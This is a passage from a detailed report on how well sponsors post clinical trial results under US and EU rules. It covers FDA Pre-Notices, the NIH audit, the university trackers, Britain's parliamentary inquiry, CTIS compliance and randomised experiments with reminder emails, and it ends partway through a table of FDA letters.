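The tracker counts only trials that ended on or after 18 January 2017. The FDA described otherwise similar criteria for its count, but King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the agency did not disclose the period it examined or the mix of drug and device trials. If the FDA's count goes back to 2008, it includes years when reporting was much rarer. The agency can also see data that the public cannot, including the registry's label for each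 trial, but it didn't describe how it decided which studies were highly likely to be covered.

The FDA wrote to sponsors of more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. If those trials are the 29.6%, as King & Spalding assume, the agency's whole set contains a little over 10,000 trials, about half the tracker's total two years earlier. That suggests the FDA's set covers a shorter period or uses a stricter test of which trials count. The estimate is uncertain, however, because the letters also went to sponsors whose results had not cleared the registry's review, and the agency may not have written about every trial with missing results.

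The Lancet count also differs from the tracker's because it excluded every trial with a certificate of delay, whereas the tracker only delays counting them. Together, the figures support only the conclusion that between a fifth and a third of covered trials lacked results in the mid-2020s. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026), which draws on the tracker, still called noncompliance widespread in August 2026.

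### Voluntary compliance

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, based on the tracker's assumption that it had notified every late sponsor immediately. They found no fines and no public record of any other enforcement under the Final Rule.

When asked about this in May 2018, a senior policy analyst at the agency replied that its goal was voluntary compliance "without having to resort to legal action". The agency's priorities included trials important to public health and sponsors who were also breaking other rules on the conduct of trials.

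UAEM tried to change that policy in February 2023 with a citizen petition, a formal request that the FDA has to answer. UAEM asked the agency to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year, set new enforcement priorities and publish the letters on a dashboard. A year later, the FDA agreed to the dashboard and to part of the request on priorities, but refused to step up enforcement. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the agency repeated that it wanted voluntary compliance and added that legal action "can be resource intensive and time-consuming".

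Enforcement would burden the agency, which would have to prove each case. Even Till Bruckner, a critic of late reporting who founded the campaign group TranspariMED, has suggested that vague laws and lengthy procedures may make enforcement hard, according to MedPath.

Public Citizen argues that the FDA has relied on voluntary compliance for long enough. Steinbrook, who directs the group's health research, wrote that problems were understandable in 2017, when the rule was new, but not six years later. The FDA had said it needed more time because the petition raised complex issues, but he countered that the duty to register a trial and report its results is simple. In the newsletter, the group was "very skeptical" that voluntary compliance and more publicity would be enough. To support its charge that the agency had done little, it cited *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov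 Reporting Requirements*, a 2021 JAMA article by Reshma Ramachandran and Joseph Ross, both of Yale, and Christopher Morten.

The FDA weighs voluntary compliance against the cost of taking sponsors to court one by one, while its critics want sponsors to believe that a fine is possible, which might take only a few cases. Erik von Elm of the University of Lausanne wrote in a comment published with the Lancet study that academic sponsors would probably make substantial efforts if the rule were enforced. The critics can cite an on-time rate that has stayed near 40%, though the FDA can respond that the overall rate rose without a single fine. There is no period with fines to compare against, so the critics' prediction remains untested.

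The FDA's tone hardened in 2026. In the April announcement Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" and mentioned their share prices. The accusation fits the overdue company trials whose results are never reported, but companies were more punctual than universities in the 2019 and 2021 figures. The March letters behind the announcement again asked for voluntary compliance. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* noted that spring that the FDA had still not collected a penalty from any sponsor. Makary had left the post by June, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the agency sent formal noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay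 and Addex, in October.

### The trials NIH paid for

NIH could put pressure on its grantees without going to court, by withholding their money. In August 2022 the HHS Office of Inspector General published an audit of how well NIH had ensured reporting, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported*. The auditors took all 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020, whether run by NIH's own scientists or at outside institutions, and compared the due date for each trial's results with the submission date.

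Sponsors or investigators had failed to report results on time for 37 of the 72 trials. Sylvie Witten, who spoke for the auditors in Federal News Network's *What good is a clinical trial if nobody knows what the results were?*, said that they had submitted results late for 12 and had submitted nothing for the other 25. They therefore reported 49% of the trials on time and 65% overall. The numbers are small, but the auditors examined every trial that met their criteria, so sampling error doesn't explain the result.

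The overall rate is close to the 63.8% in the Lancet study, which covered a similar period. So NIH's trials were about as likely to be missing results as other sponsors' trials, despite NIH's power over its grantees. The inspector general recommended that NIH take more enforcement action. NIH responded that it was improving its ability to track noncompliance, according to Hogan Lovells' *OIG audit finds lack of compliance with ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*.

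In comments to STAT that BioSpace quoted, Deborah Zarin, a former director of ClinicalTrials.gov, called it "disappointing and indeed shocking" that NIH kept stressing how hard it was to post results. Posting results was hard for a small laboratory, but NIH could afford to pay for help.

### Staff and policies at universities

Universities had meanwhile begun to pay for that help themselves. A group of American research administrators surveyed academic organisations in 2016–17, around the time the Final Rule took effect, and again in 2023, with 162 respondents. TranspariMED's *New study finds strong investments into improving clinical trial reporting* reports that the share of organisations with a policy on results reporting nearly doubled to 68%, and the share with a policy on registration rose to 74%. More than half of the policies let the institution penalise researchers who broke the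 law. A third made provision for trials whose lead researcher had moved to another job, since results are easily lost after such a move.

The organisations employed an average of 0.6 full-time-equivalent staff to track trials and help researchers through the system. NIH estimates that each set of results takes 40 hours to prepare, so that much staff time would cover about thirty sets a year if it were spent on nothing else. But most of it goes on reviewing records, chasing investigators and warning them about sanctions.

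These investments could have raised reporting rates even without the tracker. The survey cannot show whether they did, because it measured policies and staffing, not the rates themselves. The administrators who ran it belong to a national network on trial reporting, and organisations that take the subject seriously were probably more likely to respond.

Reporting at large universities, however, improved sharply in the same years. CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance* describes a UAEM study of 40 universities. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of trials it counted rose from 446 to 1,516, while the number without results fell from 138 (31%) to 101 (7%). The number of universities that had reported at least 80% of their trials rose from 16 to 36. Across all sponsors, 31% of due trials still lacked results in January 2021, a much higher share than at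 these universities.

The survey lists several possible reasons for the new staff and policies: campaigns by UAEM and TranspariMED, critical press coverage, pressure from NIH and the FDA, the redesign of ClinicalTrials.gov, and the tracker, where anyone could now look up a university's record. The effects of staffing and of naming sponsors are hard to separate, because the staff also used the tracker. Two weeks after it opened, the Bennett Institute's *Our FDAAA TrialsTracker is already helping to get new trials reported!* published emails from two people whose job was to improve reporting at major American institutions, one of them Anthony Keyes of Johns Hopkins. A hospital with nobody in that job could be on the tracker for years without anyone there reading it.

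## Europe after 2018: a tracker, a parliamentary committee and a new law

The EU Trials Tracker opened in September 2018 alongside an article in the BMJ, in which Goldacre and colleagues gave the first count of reporting under the European guideline. Of the 7,274 trials that were clearly due in January 2018, 3,601 (49.5%) had results on EUCTR. Companies had posted results for 68.1% of their due trials, and universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%.

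American companies also did better than American universities, but mostly at reporting on time, and the gap in reporting at all was modest. In Europe, Goldacre and colleagues put companies' odds of reporting at about 23 times those of other sponsors, after adjusting for sponsor size, trial phase and other features. They note that odds ratios tend to be large when an outcome is common, and the raw figures show this. Companies had about 2.1 reported trials for every unreported one and other sponsors had 0.12, so the companies' odds were 17 times as high. Their reporting rate was only about six times as high, which is still a very large gap between organisations working under the same rule.

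Sponsors that ran more trials also reported results more often. The reporting rate was 77.9% for the quarter of trials whose sponsors ran the most trials and 18.4% for the quarter whose sponsors ran the fewest. Trials stopped early had about half the odds of reporting that completed trials did. Sponsors stop trials for ordinary reasons, such as poor recruitment, but also because a drug is failing or doing harm, and doctors most need the results of trials stopped for those last two reasons.

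Goldacre and colleagues suggested that universities might not know about the duty to report results or have a system for noticing missed deadlines. A university is legally the sponsor, but the work falls to the lead researcher or to administrators, and it may be unclear which. The guideline also covered trials finished as early as 2005, whose staff might since have moved or retired. They argued that full reporting was feasible under a clear rule, because large companies had a near-perfect record. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) could run their checks on its own database. Later that month, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Targets Sponsors That Post Trial Results Too Late* (2018), the agency was planning to chase late sponsors.

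### The British committee

In Britain, pressure came from Parliament, where the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a standing group of MPs, held an inquiry into clinical trial transparency in 2018. AllTrials, UAEM's British branch, the Oxford researchers and Till Bruckner's group, TranspariMED, had all been pressing the issue, according to *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022), which Bruckner co-wrote.

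The committee published its report on 30 October 2018, seven weeks after the tracker opened. The report addressed the BMJ article's finding about universities, according to the Bennett Institute's *Trial Reporting at UK Universities* (2019). The MPs judged companies' reporting rates good but found the picture "much more mixed for universities". They recommended that every university aim for 100% compliance and called for sanctions against sponsors that did not comply.

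In January 2019 the committee's chair, Norman Lamb, wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies that sponsor trials. He asked them to post their missing results on EUCTR by that summer. He told them the committee would then hold a public hearing and invite persistent offenders to explain themselves. The letters covered only trials of medicines because the European rules applied only to those trials.

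At about the same time, the Bennett Institute published a spreadsheet of every British university's record, using data from 10 January. Of 148 universities, 41 had sponsored at least one trial on EUCTR and 28 had at least one with results due. Those 28 had posted no results for 59.7% of their due trials. Each university's row linked to its page on the tracker, so a research office that had received Lamb's letter could quickly find the trials he was complaining about.

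Keestra and colleagues compared the tracker's figures for 20 universities on 1 October 2018 and 28 June 2021. They chose the universities with the most public medical research funding and left out those with fewer than ten trials on the register. The average reporting rate rose from 29% to 91%, and every university ended above 70%. The paper's text and table differ on some details (five or six universities at 100%, and 74 or 59 results still missing) but agree on the scale of the change.

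The starting figure of 29% is less reliable than it looks because it averages the universities' percentages, giving each university equal weight. In 2018, Cambridge scored 0% with one due trial, and Dundee scored 82% with 61. When all the universities' trials are pooled, 119 of 232 due trials (51%) had results in 2018, and 737 of 796 (93%) had them in 2021.

The number of due trials therefore more than tripled in under three years. Some trials finished in that time, but on a register going back to 2004 that can hardly explain a tripling. Much of the growth probably came from universities correcting old records. The tracker counts a trial as due only once its record has an end date, so each date a university supplied for a forgotten trial could put another overdue trial on its list. Because the backlog grew while universities were clearing it, the rise in reporting is more impressive than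 the percentages suggest.

### King's College London

King's College London had 12 due trials on the tracker in October 2018, and six of them had results. By June 2021 it had 69 due trials, all with results, so it had posted 63 more sets of results. If a European set takes about as long as the 40 hours that NIH estimates for an American one, that is roughly a year and a half of work for one person.

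In its January post, the Bennett Institute singled out King's for improving its reporting "dramatically and rapidly" in the four months since the tracker opened. The committee sent its letters that same month, so the improvement probably began before they arrived, but after the BMJ article and the MPs' report.

The written policy at King's had little to do with how many trial results it reported. In 2018 King's already required researchers to register drug trials before treating the first participant and to post results within 12 months, yet half of its trials with results due had posted none. Keestra and colleagues requested the policies of all 20 universities under freedom of information law in June 2018 and June 2020, and scored each against seven criteria based on World Health Organization guidance. King's met four in 2018, and they could verify no change in 2020.

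The average policy score across all 20 universities rose from 2.8 to 4.6. The average for the thirteen that had made verifiable changes rose from 1.8 to 4.9. Six met every criterion by 2020, but another six had policies that still did not mention posting drug trial results on EUCTR.

Universities' policies often did not match their reporting. Cardiff had a perfect policy score but the lowest reporting rate of the 20, at 72%. Southampton scored zero for policy in both years and had reported seven of its eight due trials. Imperial College London did not change its written policy, but told Keestra and colleagues that it now ran workshops for lead researchers and sent reminders when results fell due. It had gone from reporting five of 19 trials to reporting 93 of 97. That suggests reminding people mattered more than the written policy, although researchers who only score documents can't observe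 most of that work.

The universities did what the committee had asked for and little more. In October 2020, only 10.2% of British university trials on ClinicalTrials.gov had results there. The committee's letters had not mentioned that registry, and the law did not require results from most of those trials to be posted on it. Keestra and colleagues take this as a sign that political pressure drove the European improvement, though the tracker and the campaigners were also adding pressure at the time.

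Their study left out hospital trusts, which are the legal sponsors of many university-led trials. *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting* (Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues, 2022) included them. It followed 14 large British sponsors, which had reported results for 105 of the 250 trials that were due in January 2018 and 768 of 814 in May 2021. The hospitals improved as much as the universities, and Manchester's hospital trust went from 0% to 100%.

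The inquiry also led the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in Britain, to adopt a strategy for getting every British trial registered and its results published. Britain began enforcing new legal rules on registration and results on 28 April 2026, according to *CTIS results in the spotlight* by Citeline, which sells compliance services to trial sponsors.

### The rate across Europe

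Reporting also rose outside Britain. TranspariMED's *Strong progress on trial reporting in Europe* (2022) reports that by April 2022, over 81% of the trials on the register that were due to have results had them.

| Date | Trials due | Overall reporting rate | Trials without results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 7,274 | 49.5% | 3,673 | Goldacre and colleagues |
| January 2019 | 8,062 | 53.6% | 3,739 | Bennett Institute |
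| May 2021 | 13,709 | 70.2% | 4,089 | Dal-Ré and colleagues |
| April 2022 | not given | over 81% | over 3,300 | TranspariMED |

These are overall reporting rates, which include late results. Sponsors posted about 6,000 sets of results between January 2018 and May 2021, but the number of trials without results still rose by about 400 because even more trials had become due to report. That number fell only in the last year of the table. In the United States, the number of trials without results tripled between 2019 and 2024.

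By May 2021, most of the missing results belonged to sponsors that the rankings drew little attention to. The ten largest companies had reported results for 2,989 of 3,024 due trials, or 98.8%. Dal-Ré and colleagues also examined 59 leading non-commercial sponsors, which had left 858 due trials unreported. Together these 69 organisations accounted for only 893 of the 4,089 missing results. The other 3,200 or so belonged to the remaining sponsors, including thousands that run only a handful of trials each. The tracker listed 5,621 sponsors, and only 130 of them had the 50 registered trials needed to appear in its main table.

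Estimates of the remaining backlog vary. TranspariMED's *European parliamentarians urge action on missing clinical trial results* describes an open letter in which a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament put it at over 3,400 trials. TranspariMED's *Missing clinical trial data* (2022) reports at least 5,488 missing results for which particular national regulators were unambiguously responsible, including an estimated 1,299 in Italy. That is far more than the tracker had shown seven months earlier, presumably because the campaigners included trials that the tracker sets aside because their records are contradictory or incomplete. Italy had an unusually large number of such trials.

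### Countries and laggards

In May 2021, Dal-Ré and colleagues compared the reporting records of the five non-commercial sponsors with the most trials with results due in each of ten countries. They also counted the trials whose registry entries were too inconsistent to tell whether results were due.

| Country | Trials due | Trials reported | Overall reporting rate | Registered trials with inconsistent data |
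|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 495 | 464 | 93.6% | 3.3% |
| Belgium | 140 | 96 | 68.6% | 15.4% |
| Germany | 230 | 133 | 57.8% | 14.5% |
| Denmark | 300 | 120 | 40.0% | 14.0% |
| Austria | 324 | 128 | 39.5% | 8.8% |
| Sweden | 69 | 24 | 34.8% | 11.8% |
| Italy | 50 | 17 | 34.0% | 48.9% |
| Netherlands | 91 | 19 | 20.9% | 14.6% |
| Spain | 39 | 4 | 10.3% | 29.2% |
| France | 78 | 3 | 3.9% | 12.5% |

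Even the low rates may make some countries look better than they are. The Dutch sponsors had 923 trials on the register, more than the five British sponsors, but only 91 had results due. Another 135 had inconsistent records, so about three-quarters of the Dutch trials counted as still running or only recently finished, compared with about a third in Britain. Dal-Ré and colleagues warn that some trials stay listed as "ongoing" long after they should have ended, and this is probably true of some Dutch trials.

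Outside Britain, the large non-commercial sponsors in the longer comparison reported results for 42 of 733 due trials (6%) in January 2018 and 564 of 1,320 (43%) in May 2021. These sponsors improved without a parliamentary committee, but by 2021 they had only reached the rate at which the British sponsors had started.

In January 2018, Germany's five large sponsors had reported results for only one of their 151 due trials. According to *First experiences with the implementation of EU Regulation 536/2014 (CTR)*, German drug law did not make clear that sponsors had to post results on EUCTR, which kept academic reporting low until universities made a considerable effort to catch up. In late 2019, TranspariMED and the German group BUKO Pharma-Kampagne reported that German universities' compliance was 7%. By May 2021, the five sponsors had reported results for 133 of 230 due trials.

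Unclear law can't be the whole explanation, however, because two universities in Munich had different reporting records under the same law and national regulators. The Technical University of Munich raised its reporting rate by 90 percentage points between 2018 and 2021, while Ludwig Maximilian University had reported results for five of 40 trials by the end of that period. The difference must lie largely in what each university did.

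Some institutions that had fallen behind caught up quickly once they started. The Medical University of Vienna had reported results for a third of its due trials in May 2021 and 95% by April 2022. San Raffaele, a hospital in Milan, went from two trials out of seven to 98%. But according to TranspariMED, two other large Italian institutions, a university hospital in Bologna and the national cancer institute in Milan, had still not posted any results, and most large Dutch universities had posted only a few.

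French public hospitals have been among the slowest to report results. The Paris hospital group AP-HP, one of the most active academic sponsors in Europe, had reported one of its 31 due trials in May 2021 and 15% by April 2022. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) cites a French government count of trials completed in 2021. Within three years, sponsors had posted results in registries for 21% of the public-sector trials and 69% of the private-sector ones. After a report from the French research and health ministries in 2025, AP-HP committed to posting the results of all the trials it funds by 2028.

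National regulators' records varied as much as sponsors'. When a trial has sites in only one country, that country's regulator is clearly the one that should chase the results. DeVito and Goldacre found results for 26.5% of these trials, compared with 60.6% of multi-country trials. Britain had results for 53.8% of its 4,057 single-country trials, the Netherlands for 7.5% and Norway for 4.7%. Romania and Latvia did better than Britain, but with only 69 reported trials between them. Companies probably run most multi-country trials, so the lower rate for single-country trials reflects universities' weak record as well as regulators' neglect.

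### Campaigners and official reminders

Campaigners used the tracker's figures first against universities and later against regulators. TranspariMED and allied groups from Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands listed 778 unreported trials at 30 leading European universities in a report covered by Clinical Trials Arena. Twenty-one groups wrote in July 2020 to 56 institutions that together had at least 931 trials without results, according to TranspariMED's *Health groups urge European universities and hospitals to make their clinical trial* (2020).

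In June 2019 the European Commission, EMA and the Heads of Medicines Agencies, a network of the national regulators' chiefs, had already published a joint letter as a general reminder to sponsors of their duty to post results. *Surfactants, Nanomedicines and Nanocarriers*, a scientific review that touches on trial registries, links the letter to an April 2019 count in which 31.8% of trials were in breach. The tracker's figure that January was 46.4%. Three months of progress can't explain such a gap, so the two counts must have covered different trials.

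In May 2021 the campaigners turned to the national regulators. TranspariMED's *European health groups demand action over 4,046 missing drug trial results* (2021) reports that 18 organisations wrote to the Heads of Medicines Agencies about the missing results. The 4,046 trials were almost 30% of the trials whose results were due, according to The BMJ's *European regulators urged to crack down on missing clinical trial results*. The agencies, EMA and the Commission promised joint action within weeks.

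That July TranspariMED (2021) set out three low-cost steps for regulators. They could write to every sponsor with overdue results, check results reporting during their existing inspections of drug safety monitoring, and update the completion status of every trial. The updates would have allowed the tracker to classify many of the records that it can't.

A later analysis by TranspariMED and its allies found that regulators in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands had begun pressing sponsors for missing results, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*. The campaigners called the effect "remarkably successful". They also found that four other agencies seemed to be doing little or nothing, according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*. Austria's inclusion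 is consistent with Vienna's rapid rise, though nobody has shown that the Austrian regulator caused it.

### A binding law and a new registry

The EU adopted a binding regulation on clinical trials in 2014, but it could not take effect until the new registry, CTIS, was ready. CTIS opened on 31 January 2022, and sponsors then had three years to adjust, according to RAPS's *Navigating the transition*. They had to use CTIS for all new drug trials from early 2023 and move any ongoing trials to it by the end of January 2025.

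The new duty looks much like the old one, except that sponsors must also post a summary that a layperson can follow. The bigger change is that national regulators can now fine a sponsor that fails to report, because every member state has written the regulation into national law.

In 2026 Bruckner, by then also a postdoctoral researcher at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, and his colleagues published the first study of compliance. The team included contributors to both Oxford trackers, according to Citeline. The registry held more than 8,400 phase 2 to 4 trials, but most were still running or had only recently ended, and 234 had reached their reporting deadline by November 2025. Of these, 116 had reported results on time and 20 late. Bruckner writes that the other 98 had not made substantive results public.

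That is an on-time rate of 49.6% and an overall reporting rate of 58.1%. The first trials to fall due under a new system are not representative. Many were short or ended early, and their sponsors were still learning the software. The study is also a preprint that no journal had reviewed. But the sponsors had known about the regulation for years, and EMA had put a lot of work into explaining the system to them. Bruckner had expected to find only a handful of missing results.

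The researchers found more than 99% of the registration data they expected on CTIS, according to STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results*. Outsiders can tell whether results are due for nearly every trial there, which missing end dates often made impossible on the older register, and the weak point is now the content of the results.

The researchers opened the documents that sponsors had posted. In 47 cases the document gave no data for at least one of the trial's primary outcomes, did not state how many people had taken part, or both. Some sponsors had blacked out the data or written that they were still analysing it. In a few cases the researchers could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Bruckner concluded that sponsors could upload "literally any junk in PDF format", because regulators never looked inside the files.

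The law requires a summary to contain 24 items, and the study checked only two, so the true compliance rate is probably even lower.

A tracker that works by checking whether a file is present, as the Oxford one does, would count those 47 documents as results. They appear to be among the 98 failures. TranspariMED's *European health groups demand action on missing clinical trial results* reports that of the 52 trials Spain's regulator was responsible for, 11 had no results, nine had a document without key data and six were late. The other 26 were on time, which matches the overall rate of about half. If all 47 were among the failures, a program that looked only for a file would have found results for 183 of the 234 trials, or 78%, compared with the 58% found by the researchers, who read the files.

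### The regulators' reply

EMA responded to the study in May 2026 by promising better guidance, better monitoring and reminders to sponsors through national contact points. On 15 June Health Action International (2026), a Dutch-based group, wrote to the chair of EMA's management board on behalf of 20 health organisations. Nineteen groups also wrote to the regulators of all 30 countries that use CTIS, sending each a list of the unreported trials it was responsible for. They asked each regulator what it had done to encourage sponsors to report, what sanctions it had imposed or planned, and whether it checked the content of the documents.

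The board's chair, Rui Santos Ivo, answered on 2 July on behalf of the regulatory network. The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) describes ensuring compliance as a responsibility shared between the member states, the Commission and EMA. CTIS already showed sponsors reminders when they logged in. EMA had now added email reminders and built a monitoring tool that let each country track its own overdue results. It would publish figures on results in its quarterly reports by the end of the year. Santos Ivo wrote that member states were considering further national measures, but he did not mention fines.

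Bruckner was delighted and called the speed of the response unprecedented. TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* lists two demands that the reply did not settle. The campaigners wanted a public dashboard for comparing sponsors and national regulators, and expected some regulators to prefer keeping their own performance private. They also wanted officials to check the quality of what sponsors post. American registry staff do this, often through several rounds of corrections, at a cost of up to $14.5 million a year.

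Officials had already sent reminders to sponsors with overdue results during 2025. According to Mondaq's *Clinical Trials Regulation In Ireland And The EU*, these led to a "substantial increase" in posted results, but the briefing gives no figures. In November 2025, about half of the trials in Bruckner's study whose results were due still did not comply with the law.

The new measures may be working better. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, wrote in November that EMA had begun publishing the promised figures and that fewer than 10% of due trials were missing results. Sponsors now receive automatic messages before, on and after the deadline. A few months earlier, one national regulator had told TranspariMED that it could not identify its overdue results, a problem EMA has since fixed. Bruckner noted that the messages don't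 seem to escalate, for instance to a formal warning letter, and that regulators still don't appear to check whether the documents are complete.

### A public tracker for CTIS

By then outsiders had built the dashboard that the campaigners wanted. CTIS.eu, run by a team in Poland, is the closest equivalent to the EU Trials Tracker for the new registry. It downloads the whole public registry every day and lists results reporting by trial and by sponsor. The site's *Weekly brief* describes it as an independent, non-profit service and invites sponsors and authorities to report errors or send a reply for publication.

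In late 2026 the site showed that sponsors had posted results on time for 1,084 (61.5%) of the 1,764 trials past their deadline. The figure was 58.5% when a summary for laypersons was also required. Another 2,214 trials had finished recruiting but had not ended, so the countdown to their deadlines had not started.

The on-time rate of 61.5% and EMA's figure of less than 10% missing measure different things. A trial that reported six months late counts as a failure in the Polish site's headline measure, but EMA counts it as having results. If both figures are right and cover roughly the same trials, sponsors had reported about three in ten trials late. Bruckner suggests another reason for the gap. The law lets sponsors postpone results for scientific reasons, and the public registry doesn't show who has done so, so CTIS.eu lists those trials as overdue while EMA may not. The American tracker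 has a similar problem with certificates of delay.

EMA's figure also seems to depend on whether a document is there, not on what it contains. If Bruckner and his colleagues had counted that way in November 2025, about 22% of due trials would have been missing results. A fall from 22% to below 10% in under a year would be real progress if the counts cover similar trials, but doctors might still not have usable results for all the other trials.

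No sponsor had yet faced a sanction for failing to report on CTIS, according to Citeline's page, written after the July reply, and Bruckner's November account mentions none. Denmark had announced penalties for unreported trials as early as 2019, under the old guideline. The closest thing to a financial penalty may be in France, where a ministry cut funding to researchers who failed to register and report their trials, according to a November 2026 headline on Bruckner's site.

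## Letters to sponsors: what followed when someone wrote to them directly (2013–2026)

MPs, campaigners and the tracker's makers all contacted British universities within a few months of one another, so nobody can tell what the MPs' letters achieved alone. Better evidence about letters comes from experiments with reminder emails and from the FDA, which wrote to American sponsors for ten years without publishing the letters.

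### Reminder emails in experiments

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Maruani and colleagues published in 2014. They identified 379 phase 4 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov whose sponsors appeared to owe results but had posted none. According to Applied Clinical Trials, all the trials had stopped recruiting and had at least one American site. Maruani and colleagues emailed the people responsible for 190 of them, chosen at random, to remind them of the legal duty to post results. The email was designed to look like a survey, according to Veeva's copy of the experiment's registry entry, *Posting of basic results of clinical trials*.

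After three months, 19% of the trials in the email group had results in the registry, compared with 13% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After six months the figures were 24% and 14%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in seventy. Preparing results takes about a week's work and the registry then reviews them, so a delay of a few months is plausible.

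Some of those results would probably have appeared without an email. In a second analysis, Maruani and colleagues left out 48 trials. The ratios they report are consistent only if all 48 had results within three months. The sponsors of those trials had presumably submitted the results before the emails went out, and the registry was still checking them. Without the 48, results appeared within six months for 20 of 164 trials in the email group (12%) and 5 of 167 in the other group (3%).

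In both analyses, the reminders produced about one extra set of results for every ten or eleven emails. That is a good return on something that costs almost nothing. But nearly nine in ten sponsors who had not already submitted results still had none on the registry six months after the reminder.

A German experiment found a similar effect on an easier task, completing a trial's registration. The German Clinical Trials Register holds hundreds of unfinished entries that the public can't see. For a master's thesis, *Nudging in clinical trial registration* (2023), Bieselt randomly divided 756 of these entries into three groups in June 2023. Researchers in one group received an email about the harm done by not registering a study, those in another received an encouraging email, and the rest received nothing. Five weeks later, researchers had completed 11% of the entries in the email groups and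 4% of the others, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2025).

The positive email produced slightly more registrations than the negative one, but the difference could be chance, according to TranspariMED's *New study suggests that simple nudges could improve clinical trial registration*. Researchers were most likely to finish entries they had started less than 200 days earlier. The registry already sent automatic reminders after two, four and eight weeks, so most of these researchers had presumably already ignored several emails.

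The experiment did not test whether reminders improve results reporting, which takes far more work than finishing a form. It also showed that reminders cannot fix delays outside a researcher's control. One researcher asked the registry to delete an entry that was more than 800 days old because an ethics committee had still not answered.

Franzen and colleagues tried a more detailed message at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. In May 2022 they emailed 92 investigators a one-page report card for each of their 155 trials. Ticks and crosses showed whether the investigator had registered the trial on time, posted summary results and linked the registry entry to any journal article, and the card explained how to fix what was missing. The team also sent a sheet summarising the relevant laws and guidelines, and warned that it would check the records again in three months. It later sent three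 more emails.

A year later, investigators had added a link to a journal article for six of the trials, one of which had also gained summary results. The team had too few trials for a control group, but none of these records had changed in the three months before the cards went out, so the cards may have prompted the links, though they had almost no effect on the reporting of results.

The Berlin trials had ended between 2014 and 2017, so some investigators were asked about work they had finished eight years earlier. Adding a link takes minutes, but posting results takes days, and Franzen and colleagues suggest that some researchers fear posting will hurt their chances of publishing in a journal. Of the 37 investigators who answered a survey, 49% agreed that the cards had helped them improve their own trial's transparency and 38% disagreed. Investigators also sent in 18 corrections to their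 cards, but only five were valid. Most of the others reflected misunderstandings of the practices or added information that the cards did not cover.

Franzen and colleagues conclude that awareness alone is probably not enough. They contrast their result with that of the Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine, which had set up a programme to support its researchers. The share of its trials breaking registration and reporting rules fell from 44% of 774 in 2015 to 2% of 1,304 in 2020. Such programmes find problem records, remind researchers before the deadline, train them and enforce a policy, so a researcher who receives a reminder can also get help.

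### The FDA's private letters

The FDA's Pre-Notices go further than reminders by setting a 30-day deadline and mentioning fines and criminal prosecution. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used freedom of information law to obtain all 58 Pre-Notices that the agency issued from 2013 to 29 April 2021. Of these, 57 concerned missing results and one a missing registration.

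By 17 August 2021, more than 90% of the 57 recipients had submitted the missing information. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) reports that those that did took a median of 22 days.

The FDA did not publish the letters until December 2023, so these sponsors were responding to a private warning. The tracker had been open for two years when most of the letters went out, and anyone could look up an overdue sponsor there.

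The study had no comparison group, and the FDA chose whom to write to. According to the agency's reply to a petition (FDA, 2024), software first uses the registry and the agency's records to flag trials that may be overdue. Staff then check whether the law applies to each trial, which can mean reading confidential documents the sponsor filed with the agency. They also check whether the sponsor has other overdue trials. Fewer than 5% of Pre-Notices have come from inspections or complaints.

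This procedure probably raises the response rate. The FDA writes only when it is fairly sure that results are due, so few recipients can reply that their trial is exempt. Many recipients probably also have an application before the agency, or hope to, which gives them good reason to stay on good terms with it. But the FDA says it gives priority to sponsors that break the rules often, and those should be harder to persuade.

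Ramachandran told Craven that she could not see "any kind of rhyme or reason" for the choice of trials. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 32 cases for UAEM, reports that most seemed to follow the agency's risk-based approach, but that only 22% of the Pre-Notices closely met its criteria. If the FDA did choose haphazardly, it used its time poorly, but the response rate is more believable because the agency wasn't picking the sponsors most likely to comply.

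Selection can't easily explain the speed, either. Sponsors that had missed their deadlines, in some cases by years, posted results within weeks of a letter. In the control group of Maruani's experiment, only 14% of trials had results posted within six months, even counting those probably already in review. The 90% figure might not hold for a wider mailing, but the letters clearly caused much of the reporting.

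The figure is weak evidence about some kinds of sponsor, because most Pre-Notices went to companies, fewer to universities and other organisations, and none to a federal agency, although NIH was responsible for many trials without results.

FDA now publishes a list, *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*, that gives the date of each letter up to September 2024. The number of letters was uneven from year to year. The last row is the total of 232 that Wicks and Clissold (2026) gave on 24 April 2026 in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, minus the rows above.

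| Period | Pre-Notices sent |
|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 14 |
| 2015–2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 26 |
| 2022 | 20 |
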